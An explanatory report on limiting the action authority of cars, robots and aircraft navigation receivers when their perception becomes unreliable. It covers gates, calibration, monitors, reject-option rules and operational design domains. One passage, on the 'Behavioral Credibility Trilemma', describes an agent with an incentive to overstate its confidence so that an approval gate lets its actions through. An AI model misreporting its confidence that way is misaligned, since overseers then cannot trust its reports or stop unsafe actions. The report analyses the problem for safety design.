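# Limiting what an AI system may do when its perception becomes unreliable

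## What tying authority to perception means

Automated systems that move through the physical world, such as driverless cars, drones and warehouse robots, perceive their surroundings better at some times than others. One way to keep them safe is to let them do less when they perceive badly. Makers of automated vehicles do this when they declare an operational design domain (the conditions for which they built the system). Armed forces do something similar when they require positive identification of a target before anyone fires, as do machine-learning researchers when they build models that abstain from answering.

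A self-driving car on a two-lane country road might be allowed to overtake in clear air, but only to follow the vehicle ahead in light fog, and be required to stop at the next safe place in dense fog. The set of actions the car may take without further approval is its *action authority*, which shrinks as the fog thickens. Overtaking is ruled out first because it requires a clear view of much more road than following does. If overtaking takes ten seconds at 80 km/h and an oncoming car is travelling at the same speed, the two cars cover about 450 metres between them. To follow, the car needs a reliable estimate of the position of one vehicle a few dozen metres ahead, and room to brake.

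Human drivers already follow rules of this kind. Germany's road traffic code, the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung* (2013), requires drivers to go slowly enough to stop within the distance they can see, and lets them overtake only if they can see that they will not hinder oncoming traffic at any point. When fog, snow or rain cuts visibility below 50 metres, nobody may exceed 50 km/h, vehicles over 7.5 tonnes may not overtake at all, and a driver carrying dangerous goods must, if necessary, find the next suitable place to park. The code restricts that driver more than others who can see equally well because a mistake would do more harm.

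The 50-metre rule is a *gate*, a rule that permits or forbids an action depending on a measure of reliability. Its *threshold*, the value at which the gate switches, is 50 metres. *Perception reliability* is how often a system reads its surroundings correctly in a given kind of situation. It covers inference as well as sensing, so a sharp image that the software misreads lowers reliability just as a blurred one does. Visibility is only a convenient stand-in for reliability. The *fallback* is what the system does when it loses authority. In this case, the car slows, stops or hands control to a person.

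*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) puts a gate for machines into law. It covers automated lane keeping, in which the car steers, brakes and accelerates by itself on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. It separates the top speed that a manufacturer declares for optimum conditions from the "maximum operational speed", which depends on what the sensors can do in current conditions. To declare 60 km/h, the manufacturer must show that the car reliably recognises a target 46 metres ahead. For 100 km/h the distance is 90 metres, and for 130 km/h it is 150. These distances assume braking at 5 m/s², at which a car needs about 130 metres to stop from 130 km/h. That leaves some 20 metres, or half a second, for the system to react and the brakes to take effect. On the road, the system must adapt its top speed to the range it actually has, so its authority mostly falls by degrees. In bad enough conditions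 it may have to slow down, return control to the driver or refuse to switch on.

### Confidence, and what it leaves out

A gate can also use the system's own *confidence*, its score for how likely its reading is to be right. *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy* (Gaus, Charaja and Haeufle, 2026) describes the simplest version. A model assigns each input x an uncertainty score u(x), and the robot acts if u(x) ≤ τ, a set threshold. Otherwise it *defers*, passing the case to a person or another system or, in the paper's simulation, switching to a cautious default manoeuvre. *Coverage* is the share of cases in which the robot acts, and *selective risk* is the error rate among those cases. Lowering τ normally reduces both. In one of the paper's tests, on first-person video of human activities, the model was wrong 36.5% of the time when it acted on everything and 19.9% of the time when it acted only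 on the tenth of cases where it was most confident.

A gate can make use of a system's confidence only if that confidence rises and falls with the system's reliability. The usual test is *calibration*, which means, for example, that 90% of the judgements made with 90% confidence should be right. But a system can be calibrated on average even if its confidence doesn't fall when conditions worsen. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a car always reports 95% confidence, and that its readings are right 99% of the time in clear air and 59% of the time in fog. If a tenth of its driving is in fog, it is right 95% of the time overall. Its calibration is perfect, yet a gate that depends on its confidence will never close, even in fog. A gate needs calibration within each kind of condition, or at least a score that drops when errors become more likely.

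People often confuse the reliability of a system's perception with the system's confidence. They also tend to assume that someone outside the system could tell if the two no longer matched. Such an outside check is often a *runtime monitor*, which *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) describes as a fault-tolerance mechanism that continuously monitors a learned component's behaviour, inputs and outputs and can trigger mitigation when it finds an anomaly.

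Suppose a car is driving west at sunset, and glare washes out the camera image so that a stopped lorry disappears into the white. The software finds no obstacle and reports a clear road at 97% confidence, although its perception is no longer reliable. A monitor that counts saturated pixels would probably notice the problem, but one that checks only whether the camera delivers its frames on time would not. The effect of glare on detection is well documented. Standard detectors trained on an older set of traffic-sign images performed drastically worse on *GLARE* (2022), a collection of sign images taken in sun glare, and training on glare images improved them greatly. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) uses the term "silent failure" for cases where a system acts with high apparent confidence on a wrong or incomplete picture of the world while the software keeps running. The definition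 is useful, though Or heads a company in this field and has an interest in the problem looking large.

In ordinary cars, what a system reports can already differ from what it perceives. In *Silence Is Not Assurance*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026) studied lane keeping assistance, which steers a car back towards the middle of its lane and shows on the dashboard whether it detects the lane markings. They used 39,800 seconds of real driving in 13 models from three manufacturers. They could not compare the display with the truth, because manufacturers keep the internal perception secret and no label exists for whether markings were perceivable in a given second, which varies continuously with wear, contrast, light and the camera. Instead, they used the pattern of agreement between three imperfect signals (the display, the confidence of a separate vision system watching the same road, and the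 driver's steering) to estimate how often each was right. By this estimate, the display reported "not detected" in 47% of the seconds in which the markings were hard to perceive, while the separate system's confidence was low in 80% of them.

The estimate assumes that the three signals err independently once the true state is fixed. Two cameras facing the same low sun may well fail together, which would tend to make both look better than they are. The dashboard symbol is also coarse, and the lane keeping software may have computed a lower internal confidence that its makers chose not to display. That would make no difference to the driver, but it matters a great deal whether a gate reads the symbol or the internal confidence.

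A monitor can err in two ways, and Yang and colleagues describe both for the display. It can raise the alarm while perception is adequate, and if it does so often, drivers discount the warning or switch the function off. It can also fail to raise the alarm after perception has degraded, which Yang and colleagues consider more damaging because the driver gets no warning when a lane departure is most likely. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) applies the same standard to monitors in general. A good monitor makes the system safer without making it less available, whereas one that always raised the alarm would miss no failures but make the car unusable.

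### Gates, fixed levels and interlocks

A warehouse robot illustrates how a gate differs from two older ways of limiting a machine. The first is a mechanical interlock, such as a bumper switch that cuts power to the robot's wheels on contact. The switch can break, but it responds to contact directly through a wire, without an estimate that could be overconfident. It also cannot detect a pallet two metres away.

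Suppose instead that the site manager caps the robot at walking pace in every aisle, at all hours. That is a fixed level of autonomy. Levels 0 to 5 of driving automation are fixed in the same sense. They describe how a driving feature divides the work between machine and person, and a feature's level does not change in fog. A fixed limit needs no measurement during operation, so measurement errors cannot affect it. But someone has to choose it for the worst conditions the robot might meet, or accept that it will allow too much in those conditions.

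A gate responds to the conditions of the moment. Or works through a case. The robot moves at 1.2 m/s, takes 0.25 seconds to react, brakes at 1.6 m/s² and keeps a margin of 0.2 metres. Its stopping distance is

1.2 × 0.25 + 1.2² / (2 × 1.6) + 0.2 = 0.95 metres.

If something blocks part of the robot's view and it can confirm only 0.8 metres of free space, the gate should refuse the move, however sensible the plan and however confident the planner. The robot could still go ahead at 1.0 m/s, which needs 0.76 metres by the same formula. The gate compares what the action requires with what perception can currently support, so it works only if the 0.8-metre figure is accurate. If the robot is using a stale map that shows the aisle as empty, the gate will allow the move and the robot will drive into the pallet.

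In driving research, the same idea appears as capability monitoring. *A Prototypical Expert-Driven Approach Towards Capability-Based Monitoring of Automated Driving Systems* (2024) describes a vehicle that assesses its capabilities as it drives and may have to adapt its behaviour when they fall. These capabilities include more than perception. In *Defining the operating environment*, University of York guidance for car makers, Hawkins separates limits on perceiving, such as a camera that works poorly in bright sunlight at oblique angles, from limits on acting, such as longer stopping distances on water or ice. Gates on perception deal with only the first kind of limit, but a car on black ice in clear air should also slow down, even though it perceives well.

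### The argument in four premises

The case for gating is that a gated system should be safer than the same system with fixed high authority, and more useful than one with fixed low authority. It rests on four premises:

1. Reliability varies with context, and actions differ in what an error costs.
2. The system, or something watching it, can detect a drop in reliability in time.
3. The fallback is safer than carrying on.
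4. The signal that the gate reads stays truthful under training, commercial pressure and attack.

Hawkins asks for something similar from anyone who wants to show that an automated vehicle is safe. The requirements, which do not include truthfulness under pressure, are that the vehicle operates safely within its defined conditions, detects when those conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state.

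If the reliability of the car's perception did not vary, tests before sale would settle what the car may do, and the gate would always be open or always be shut. If reliability varied but every error did equal harm, a gate would still help, but one threshold would serve for every action, and the special rule for dangerous goods in fog would be unnecessary. Few people would deny outright that reliability varies and that some errors do more harm than others. How much a gate improves on a fixed limit depends on how large these differences are, which the premise does not specify.

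Detection is more doubtful, largely because it has to happen in time. At 130 km/h a car covers 36 metres every second. If a monitor takes three seconds to recognise a fog bank, the car has used up 108 of the 150 metres that the United Nations regulation requires at that speed. If detection fails or comes late, the gate stays open while reliability falls, and the result can be worse than having no gate, since people who trust one may watch the road less. The designer would then have to return to a fixed level of authority, set for the worst conditions that the monitor might miss.

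The premise about the fallback is a comparison, and it can fail even when stopping sounds prudent. A car that halts in a live lane in dense fog has swapped the risk of hitting something for the risk that something hits it. The code of the Bundesministerium der Justiz forbids stopping at narrow places and where the view of the road is poor, and it sends the tanker driver to a suitable parking place, which the driver has to find in the same fog. Formal treatments can hide the difficulty. Gaus and colleagues choose the threshold that minimises an expected cost,

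J(τ) = C_err × Risk(τ) × Cov(τ) + C_def × (1 − Cov(τ)),

where Risk is the selective risk, Cov is the coverage, and C_err and C_def are the costs of an error and of a deferral. They point out that the formula gives deferral a fixed cost and leaves out failures of the fallback. If the fallback is in fact more dangerous than carrying on, every correct closing of the gate does harm, and better detection only does the harm more reliably. The remedy would lie elsewhere, in a better fallback or in not setting out.

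Truthfulness and detection fail for different reasons. A monitor that misses fog because fog is hard to measure may err in either direction, while pressure to misreport favours more authority. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) sets up a decision problem in which an agent reports its confidence, and the report determines the chance that its action is approved. An unapproved action earns nothing, so the agent has a reason to overstate its confidence, even though it also earns a separate score for calibration. A manufacturer whose customers complain about needless warnings has a similar reason to make the system slower to report doubt. An attacker who can raise the confidence score gains the car's full authority without touching the gate. If the premise of truthfulness is false, the gate opens when it should be shut, and the log still shows it working as designed.

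## How certain a system must be before each action

If errors differ in what they cost, a system should need more certainty for some actions than for others, and a short calculation shows how much. Take a hospital delivery robot whose software reads the corridor ahead as empty. If the robot drives on and someone is standing there, the result is worse than waiting would have been by an amount L. If the robot waits and the corridor was empty after all, the needless delay costs B. Let p be the probability that the reading is right. Driving on has an expected loss of (1 − p) × L and waiting has one of p × B, so the robot should drive only if

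(1 − p) × L < p × B, which is the same as p > L / (L + B).

The threshold depends only on how bad a collision is relative to a needless wait. If the two are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a collision is nine times as bad, the threshold is 0.9, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 0.99.

Suppose the robot can creep forward behind a soft bumper, drive at walking pace, or tow oxygen cylinders at walking pace, with illustrative cost ratios of 1, 9 and 99 respectively. If B is 1, the expected losses are as follows.

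| Action | L / B | Threshold | Loss from acting at 0.995 | Loss from acting at 0.93 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creep forward | 1 | 0.50 | 0.005 | 0.07 |
| Drive at walking pace | 9 | 0.90 | 0.045 | 0.63 |
| Tow cylinders | 99 | 0.99 | 0.495 | 6.93 |
| Wait instead | | | 0.995 | 0.93 |

At a confidence of 0.995, the robot may creep, move at walking pace, or tow. When the lights fail and its confidence falls to 0.93, it may no longer tow, because the expected loss from towing is now over seven times that from waiting. It would not be allowed to move at walking pace below 0.9, or to creep below 0.5. These limits assume that the confidence is calibrated in a dark corridor as well as a bright one.

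A single on/off switch applies the same threshold to every action. If the robot faces each of the three choices once at 0.93 certainty, the graded rule has a total expected loss of 0.07 + 0.63 + 0.93 = 1.63. A switch with a threshold of 0.99 stops all three actions, for a loss of 2.79, while one with a threshold of 0.9 permits all three, for a loss of 7.63. The graded rule's advantage shrinks as the loss ratios for the three actions get closer together.

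Grading also has drawbacks that these sums leave out. A robot whose confidence hovers around a threshold may start and stop repeatedly. Designers can prevent this by requiring more confidence to resume an action than to continue it. A robot with three modes is also harder for nurses to learn than one that either moves or doesn't.

### Declining at a fixed price

An early version of this rule comes from machines that read print. Chow's *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (1957) treated the recognition of smudged or badly printed characters as a decision problem with penalties set in advance. The machine could also reject a character instead of identifying it. Chow returned to the trade-off between errors and rejections in 1970.

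Chow's rule is a special case of the formula above, in which holding back costs the same whether or not the reading was right. Say that a wrong letter costs L and a rejection costs d, perhaps for a clerk's time. Naming the letter wrongly is then worse than rejecting it by L − d, and rejecting it is worse than naming it rightly by d. With these two amounts in place of L and B, the threshold becomes

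(L − d) / ((L − d) + d) = 1 − d / L.

If the penalty is 1 for an error and 0.2 for declining to answer, a system that reads letters should name a letter only when its probability of being right exceeds 0.8. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses the same numbers to point out that the decision depends only on which side of this threshold the probability falls. Probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision, so a gate doesn't have to estimate the exact probability.

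For a moving machine, the harm from declining to act usually varies with the situation. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version of Chow's rule in which the rejection cost varies from case to case. If pulling into an empty lay-by is 2% as bad as a crash, a car should carry on only if its certainty that it can do so safely is above 0.98. If its only option is to stop in the fast lane, and that is 30% as bad as a crash, it should carry on at any certainty above 0.7. The required certainty should therefore be lowest where stopping is most dangerous, even if the car sees badly there.

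In tests by Gaus and colleagues, the penalties assigned to errors and deferrals mattered far more than the choice of uncertainty score. When the penalty for an error was small relative to that for a deferral, the best policy was to act on everything. When it was 20 times as large as that for a deferral, the best threshold on their uncertainty score fell from 1.0 to 0.236, and the robot deferred often. In their navigation simulation, letting the robot act more often raised the collision rate from 7% to 35%, while the four main ways of scoring uncertainty gave nearly the same collision rate once the robot acted equally often under each. The simulation is very simple, with three possible manoeuvres, but it suggests that a designer with limited time should spend it on setting the penalties.

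### Seeing far enough to stop

For a moving vehicle, much of the problem reduces to a distance. As with the warehouse robot, the reaction distance and the braking distance together have to fit within the range D at which the vehicle reliably detects an obstacle:

v × t + v² / (2a) ≤ D,

where v is the speed, t the reaction time and a the braking deceleration. With t = 0.5 s and a = 5 m/s², a range of 100 metres permits about 29 m/s (105 km/h), and a range of 30 metres permits 15 m/s (54 km/h). Losing 70% of the range costs only about half the speed, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed. The formula assumes that the obstacle stands still. If an oncoming car has to brake as well, each can use only half the range, and 100 metres permits 20 m/s.

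A car's detection range depends on how reliable detection must be, which in turn depends on how much worse it is to miss a pedestrian than to drive more slowly than necessary. Suppose a car recognises 90% of pedestrians by the time they are 60 metres away and 99% by 30 metres. A designer who accepts 90% can let the car drive at 22 m/s, but one who requires 99% must limit it to 15 m/s.

Courts and legislators had a version of this rule long before cars could steer themselves. The American counterpart to the German traffic code's version is called the *assured clear distance ahead*. The *Driving at Night* section of the Georgia DDS driver's manual gives the reach of low-beam headlights as about 250 feet (76 metres) and tells drivers to keep their stopping distance within it. For a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 5 m/s², this means a maximum speed of about 76 km/h.

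States have disagreed about whether breaking the rule is negligence in itself. LexPlug's *Smith, R. v. Wells, A* summarises a 2019 Pennsylvania case in which a driver on a turnpike failed to stop behind a car that had halted for traffic. The court treated a breach of the rule as negligence in itself unless the driver has a valid excuse. The North Carolina General Assembly's *An Act to Amend G.S. 20-141 to Define the Degree of Liability* (1977) provides that failing to stop within the range of one's headlights or vision is not negligence in itself.

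How people actually drive may explain some of the leniency. According to Leibowitz, Owens and Tyrrell (1998), most drivers routinely break the rule at night, though not necessarily out of recklessness. A machine that followed it strictly on low beams would often be slower than the traffic around it.

eCFR's *Safe speed (Rule 6)* sets no numerical limits, but requires every vessel to go slowly enough to avoid a collision and to stop within a distance appropriate to the conditions. It lists visibility first among the factors to consider, which also include traffic density and how well the ship stops and turns. Nautical Know How's *Rule 19* adds that a power-driven vessel in or near restricted visibility must have its engines ready for immediate manoeuvre. In the formula, fog reduces D, and the crew compensates by reducing both v and t.

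### Protection levels and alert limits in aviation

Aviation has worked out in more detail than road or sea traffic how to compare what perception supports with what an action requires. A pilot descending through cloud on satellite navigation cannot see whether the displayed position is right. EGNOS, a European system, broadcasts GPS corrections by satellite, along with data from which the aircraft's receiver calculates a bound on its position error, called the *protection level*. The *alert limit* is the largest position error that a given operation can tolerate. In *Reduction of System Time to Alert on SBAS*, Renazé, Bourga and colleagues define the *time to alert* as the longest permitted delay in warning the user that something is out of tolerance. The satellite system's share of that delay starts when the actual error exceeds the protection level.

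The service definition for EGNOS lists what international aviation standards require for each operation:

| Operation | Horizontal alert limit | Vertical alert limit | Time to alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| En route, oceanic | 7.4 km | none | 5 min |
| En route, terminal area | 1.85 km | none | 15 s |
| Non-precision approach | 556 m | none | 10 s |
| Approach with vertical guidance (APV-I) | 40 m | 50 m | 10 s |
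| Category I precision approach | 40 m | 35 to 10 m | 6 s |

For APV-I, an aircraft approach with vertical guidance, the position must be accurate to 16 metres horizontally and 20 metres vertically 95% of the time. The chance of a dangerous error without a timely alarm must also not exceed 2 in 10 million in any approach.

Suppose the receiver calculates a vertical protection level of 60 metres. The true error is probably only a few metres, since EGNOS has a stated vertical accuracy of 4 metres. But the receiver can no longer rule out, with the certainty the standard requires, that the aircraft is more than 50 metres lower than the display shows, so the pilot may not fly the approach. *ARAIM TSG Reference ADD v3.1*, a design document for another way of checking satellite positions, also requires both protection levels to be below the alert limits for a comparable approach, which are 50 metres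 vertically and 40 metres horizontally.

The time limits tighten near the ground because an aircraft flying at 70 m/s down a three-degree slope loses about 37 metres of height in ten seconds and 22 metres in six. A false position that lasts five minutes over an ocean, with kilometres of clearance, does much less harm.

An aircraft's navigation receiver can lose authority in steps as its position becomes less certain. According to a receiver manual on ManualsOnline, the unit checks its position against horizontal and vertical limits 60 seconds before the aircraft reaches the point where the final approach begins. If either check fails, the unit downgrades the approach, withdraws vertical guidance and tells the pilot to use the higher minimum altitudes of a non-precision approach. A receiver with a horizontal protection level of 100 metres cannot support the original approach but is more than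 accurate enough for a non-precision one. The pilot can continue on that basis only if minimums for a non-precision approach have been published.

Requiring a system to be more certain before it acts makes it available less often. On 21 March 2025, EGNOS (2025) announced that LPV-200, its most demanding service level, was unavailable north of 60° latitude, and it did not announce full recovery until 3 July. Aviation can tolerate such outages better than most fields because a pilot who learns of one before take-off can plan a different approach or airport.

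### Choosing by the worst plausible outcome

The alert limit guards against the worst error that the receiver cannot rule out, whereas the cost formula averages over all errors. Economists would call the first approach risk-averse and the second risk-neutral. Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, worked out a general theory of the risk-averse kind. Their system reports a *prediction set*, a list of outcomes that contains the true one with a probability of at least 1 − α, say 95%. The decision-maker looks up the worst outcome on the list for each action and picks the action whose worst outcome is best:

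a = arg max over actions of (min over y in C(x) of u(a, y)),

where C(x) is the set for case x and u(a, y) is the value of action a if the truth is y. Kiyani and colleagues prove that if the decision-maker knows nothing except the set and its guarantee, no other rule has a better worst case. They also prove that a suitably designed set loses nothing. An agent who wants the highest value it can count on with probability 1 − α does as well with the set as with the full probabilities. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* (2026) gives a compact reason: for any one action, that value equals the best worst case over all sets that contain the truth often enough.

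Their main example is a classifier that reads chest X-rays, with these values for each action:

| True condition | No action | Antibiotics | Quarantine | More tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Pneumonia | 0 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| COVID-19 | 0 | 3 | 10 | 8 |
| Lung opacity | 1 | 4 | 4 | 10 |

If the set contains only "normal", the rule picks taking no action, which has a value of 10. If it contains "normal" and "COVID-19", taking no action could be worth as little as 0 and quarantine as little as 2, while more tests are worth at least 4, so the rule picks more tests. It does the same for any set with two or more conditions.

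A risk-neutral doctor would use the cost formula instead. Suppose the only possibilities are normal and COVID-19. For a patient with COVID-19, doing nothing is worse than testing by 8, and for a normal patient, testing is worse than doing nothing by 6. The doctor would therefore do nothing only if the probability that the patient is normal is at least 8/14, or 57%. On real X-rays, a risk-neutral policy had the highest average value but did nothing for over 60% of the patients with COVID-19. The risk-averse policy, at α = 0.02, did nothing for less than 10% of them, and its average value was less than 5% lower.

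The decision rule was probably only partly to blame. According to the table, doing nothing beats testing only when the forecast gives "normal" a probability above 54%, so the model must have assigned most of those sick patients a better-than-even chance of being healthy. The risk-averse rule protected patients against a poor forecast. In a second test, on film recommendations, it cut bad recommendations by 75% at α = 0.05 but lowered the average value by 15%.

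This kind of risk-averse rule also does not account for how bad the outcomes outside the set are. If the value of leaving COVID-19 untreated changes from 0 to −1,000, the cost formula raises the threshold for doing nothing from 57% to 99.4%, but the risk-averse rule at α = 0.05 would still do nothing for a patient with a 5% chance of COVID-19. For rare catastrophes, the risk-averse rule can therefore be riskier than the cost formula unless the designer makes α very small, as aviation does. *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) proposes a rival rule that scores actions by a worst-case risk that depends on both α and the set.

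Another weakness is that the 95% is an average over all decisions. Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* that a dangerous action can look acceptable because safe actions raise the average. They therefore require the guarantee to hold separately for each action, among the cases in which the system picks it, and give each action its own threshold. For example, overtaking would have to be safe 95% of the time when a car overtakes, however safely the car follows other vehicles.

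The sets determine which action the system picks, and the guarantee for each action in turn constrains the sets, so the problem is circular. On the X-ray task, the paper's method was the only one to keep the guarantee for every action. It made fewer critical errors than the other methods, though its worst-case value was slightly lower. It also chose quarantine in 2.7% of cases, which the other methods never did. But its sets contained 3.4 of the four conditions on average, so they ruled out very little, and with the values in the table above, sets that large mostly lead to more tests.

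Both methods assume that the system's action doesn't affect what it is trying to predict. This assumption suits reading an X-ray better than driving in traffic, where an oncoming driver may give way only if the car edges forward. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) deals with such cases by constructing a separate set of likely outcomes for each action, and examines what guarantee those sets need to justify choosing an action by its worst likely outcome.

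### Acting in order to see better

"More tests" is an unusual entry in a table of treatments because its benefit comes from the decision that follows. Many physical systems have similar options. A car can slow down, a drone can circle, and a robot can turn its camera. Knowledge of Sea's *Part B* explains that one of the rules for ships requires them to slow down or stop to gain time to assess the situation. British guidance for mariners, *MGN 369 MF Amendment 1*, describes posting additional lookouts in poor visibility as prudent.

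The cost formula can show when a second look is worthwhile. Return to the hospital robot with the oxygen cylinders at a confidence of 0.93, where waiting costs 0.93 and driving 6.93. Suppose that slowing down for another look costs 0.1, and that the second look confirms the first 95% of the time if the corridor is empty and 5% of the time if it isn't. After a confirmation, the probability that the corridor is empty is

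0.93 × 0.95 / (0.93 × 0.95 + 0.07 × 0.05) = 0.996,

which is above the threshold of 0.99, so the robot may go. The expected cost of the whole plan is about 0.49. That includes the price of looking, the remaining risk of a collision and the occasional needless wait, and it is little more than half the cost of simply waiting.

The calculation assumes that the second look is independent of the first. If glare or a dirty lens caused the first error, a second image from the same spot will probably repeat it, and the robot will become more confident without any new information. Moving to a different angle or using another sensor is more useful than taking another picture from the same spot.

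A rule that forbids all movement when confidence is low also blocks the movements that could restore it, so the robot may remain stuck until someone retrieves it. The confidence threshold for creeping forward should therefore be low, for a reason not included in the table of costs.

### Costs without a common scale and cases without a record

Putting a collision and a late delivery on one scale can seem arbitrary, and Kiyani and colleagues accept that in some settings people will struggle to state their values as numbers. They suggest methods that would only need people to rank the actions by preference. Two existing methods avoid part of the problem because they don't need a number for how bad it is to decline to act. One caps the error rate among the cases in which the system acts and lets it act as often as possible. The other fixes how often the system must act and makes the error rate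 as low as possible. In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) compare these methods with Chow's approach and prove that all three lead to the same kind of policy, which acts whenever the expected loss in the case at hand is below some threshold.

A cap on the average error rate can allow some actions that are much riskier than the cap. Suppose a hospital allows its robot an error rate of 1%. The robot could make nine tenths of its trips at a risk of 0.1% and the rest at a risk of 9%, and still meet the cap. Setting a cap also involves comparing the harm of errors with the harm of delays. Anyone who sets a threshold of 0.99 implicitly treats a wrong action as 99 times as bad as a needless wait. It seems better to state the ratio so that people can debate it.

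The ratio does not account for who bears each loss. Because the person in the corridor bears the collision while the hospital bears the delay, a threshold that minimises their combined loss may still be unfair to that person.

The more serious problem is that models lack trustworthy probabilities in new situations. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) separates two reasons for a model to abstain. A case may be ambiguous, as when an empty corridor looks much like an occupied one in dim light. Or it may be novel, resembling nothing in the training data, so the model's probability may mean little. For novel cases, a separate filter can compare the input with the training data before it reaches the model. Such a filter works with any model, but it cannot learn from the model's mistakes.

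Even in familiar situations, estimated probabilities contain errors. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that, with such errors, Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between misclassifications and rejections, and recommends a different threshold for each class of object. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (2025) shows that a risk-neutral agent with m possible actions can do no better than to act as if its forecasts were correct, even if they pass only m particular tests. But forecasts that pass those tests in a familiar building can still fail them in a new one.

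High thresholds are also the hardest to check. To show with 95% confidence that a robot's readings are wrong less than 10% of the time, a tester needs about 29 readings in a row without an error. For 1%, the tester needs about 300, all from the kind of situation in question. No such readings exist for a situation that nobody has met before. For actions that require high certainty, the designer may therefore do better to reduce L than to estimate p more finely, by giving the robot a softer bumper, a lower speed or a lighter load, so that it can act safely on less certainty.

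## Operational design domains in automated driving

A car maker can declare an *operational design domain* (ODD) to try to keep its cars out of situations for which it has no test results. The usual definition comes from J3016, a document from the engineering society SAE International that also sets out the levels of driving automation. Shakeri (2024) quotes and criticises this definition in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*. SAE defines an ODD as the "operating conditions" under which a driving system, or one of its features, is "specifically designed to function". These can include limits on weather, place and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain kinds of traffic or road.

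Two ODDs can each include conditions that the other excludes. ASAM, which writes standards for developing and testing vehicles, contrasts a slow shuttle with a system that drives on motorways. The shuttle's ODD may consist of fixed routes through a town, among pedestrians and cyclists, but the shuttle is too slow for a motorway. The motorway system may need a divided road with four lanes and may be unable to cope with a child on a bicycle.

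### Writing a domain down

The international standard ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023) gives engineers a common vocabulary for ODDs. It groups conditions into scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements. Scenery covers the road, including special structures such as bridges and temporary ones such as roadworks. Environmental conditions include air temperature, wind, rain, snow, particulates such as fog and dust, illumination and connectivity. The dynamic elements are other road users and the vehicle itself.

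ISO's *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* applies mainly to Levels 3 and 4. A Level 3 system drives by itself but may ask a person to take over, while a Level 4 system can also bring the car to safety without help. A Level 5 system would have an unlimited operational design domain.

The standard lets an engineer include a condition, exclude it or make it depend on another. An invented ODD for a motorway system might look like this:

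| Group | Condition | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Motorway with a barrier between directions | Included |
| Scenery | Tunnels and roadworks | Excluded |
| Environment | Snowfall | Excluded |
| Environment | Rain of up to 5 mm an hour | Included only up to 80 km/h |
| Dynamic elements | Pedestrians on the carriageway | Excluded |
| Dynamic elements | Own speed of up to 130 km/h | Included |

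ISO also asks for objective boundaries, so the table gives a rainfall rate instead of "light rain". An engineer can check that rate with a rain gauge, but the typical car has to infer it from an optical sensor that detects drops on the windscreen.

### The domain, the road and the car's view of it

Shakeri objects that SAE's definition leaves "operating condition" undefined and does not relate the ODD to the world around it. The proposed remedy starts from the *operational domain*, which covers all the physical surroundings that vehicles may meet. Engineers choose attributes, such as road type or the presence of pedestrians, and give each a set of possible values, D₁ to Dₙ. The operational domain is the set of all combinations,

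OD = D₁ × D₂ × … × Dₙ,

and an ODD is the part of it in which the designers meant one particular system to operate safely. If they change the sensors, the ODD may change, but the operational domain does not. Shakeri therefore considers the usual description of ISO 34503 as an "ODD taxonomy" to be a mistake, since the standard classifies roads, weather and traffic in general.

At any time and place, each attribute has an actual value. An *ODD specification* is a finite list of statements about those values. Shakeri's example has three: the road is a motorway, no pedestrians are present, and the operational speed is at most 60 km/h. The car is inside its ODD whenever all three are true.

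An operational design domain (ODD) is defined by actual road conditions, but the car can only estimate them. If the ODD excludes pedestrians and one climbs over the barrier undetected, the car has left its ODD but still classifies itself as inside. If mud covers half the camera on a dry motorway at noon, the car may no longer recognise a stopped lorry, even though it is still within its ODD. On a country road in perfect light, the car may have excellent perception but no authority to drive because the road is outside its ODD.

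A formal specification of an operational design domain cannot allow one situation and exclude another if the two differ only in an attribute it does not list. Better sensors would not remove this limit. Which attributes to list is a matter of judgement. Shakeri notes that some standards might include the type of asphalt because it affects handling, while others might leave it out as too detailed.

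### Leaving the domain

To monitor its ODD, a car first has to find the current value of each attribute. A map may supply the road type, a thermometer the air temperature and cameras the lane markings. The car then compares these values with the specification. If the limit is 5 mm of rain an hour and the estimate can be wrong by 2 mm, the car should treat any estimate above 3 mm as outside the ODD.

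At motorway speeds, comparing current conditions with the operational design domain (ODD) is too late on its own, so the car also has to anticipate leaving the ODD. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, distinguishes planned events, such as reaching the motorway exit where the journey leaves the ODD, from unplanned events, such as roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings or a load falling from a lorry. Both kinds require a *transition demand*, a request that the driver take over. If the driver does not respond, the car performs a *minimum risk manoeuvre*, normally by slowing to a stop. The 2026 UN rules call the resulting stable state a *mitigated risk condition*, while older texts call it a "minimal risk condition".

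For a planned event, the demand has to come early enough for the car to stop before the event if the driver does nothing. The driver gets at least ten seconds before the manoeuvre begins, unless there is a severe failure, and the car should then normally brake at no more than 4 m/s². At speed v, the demand must therefore start at least

10 × v + v² / (2 × 4)

metres ahead. That is about 200 metres at 60 km/h and 524 metres at 130 km/h. The regulation requires a forward detection range of only 150 metres at the higher speed, but a motorway exit is on the map, so the car does not need to see it.

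Missing lane markings may not be on any map, and the car issues a takeover demand for an unplanned event only when it detects the event. A car that recognises the gap in the markings from 150 metres at 130 km/h reaches it in just over four seconds. If it holds its speed and the driver uses the full ten seconds, it covers another 210 metres beyond the last marking. Even if it slows down, it still has to drive some distance outside its ODD. The regulation accounts for this by requiring the active system to "manage all situations including failures". In practice, the manufacturer has to set the ODD's boundary some way inside the conditions that the system can handle.

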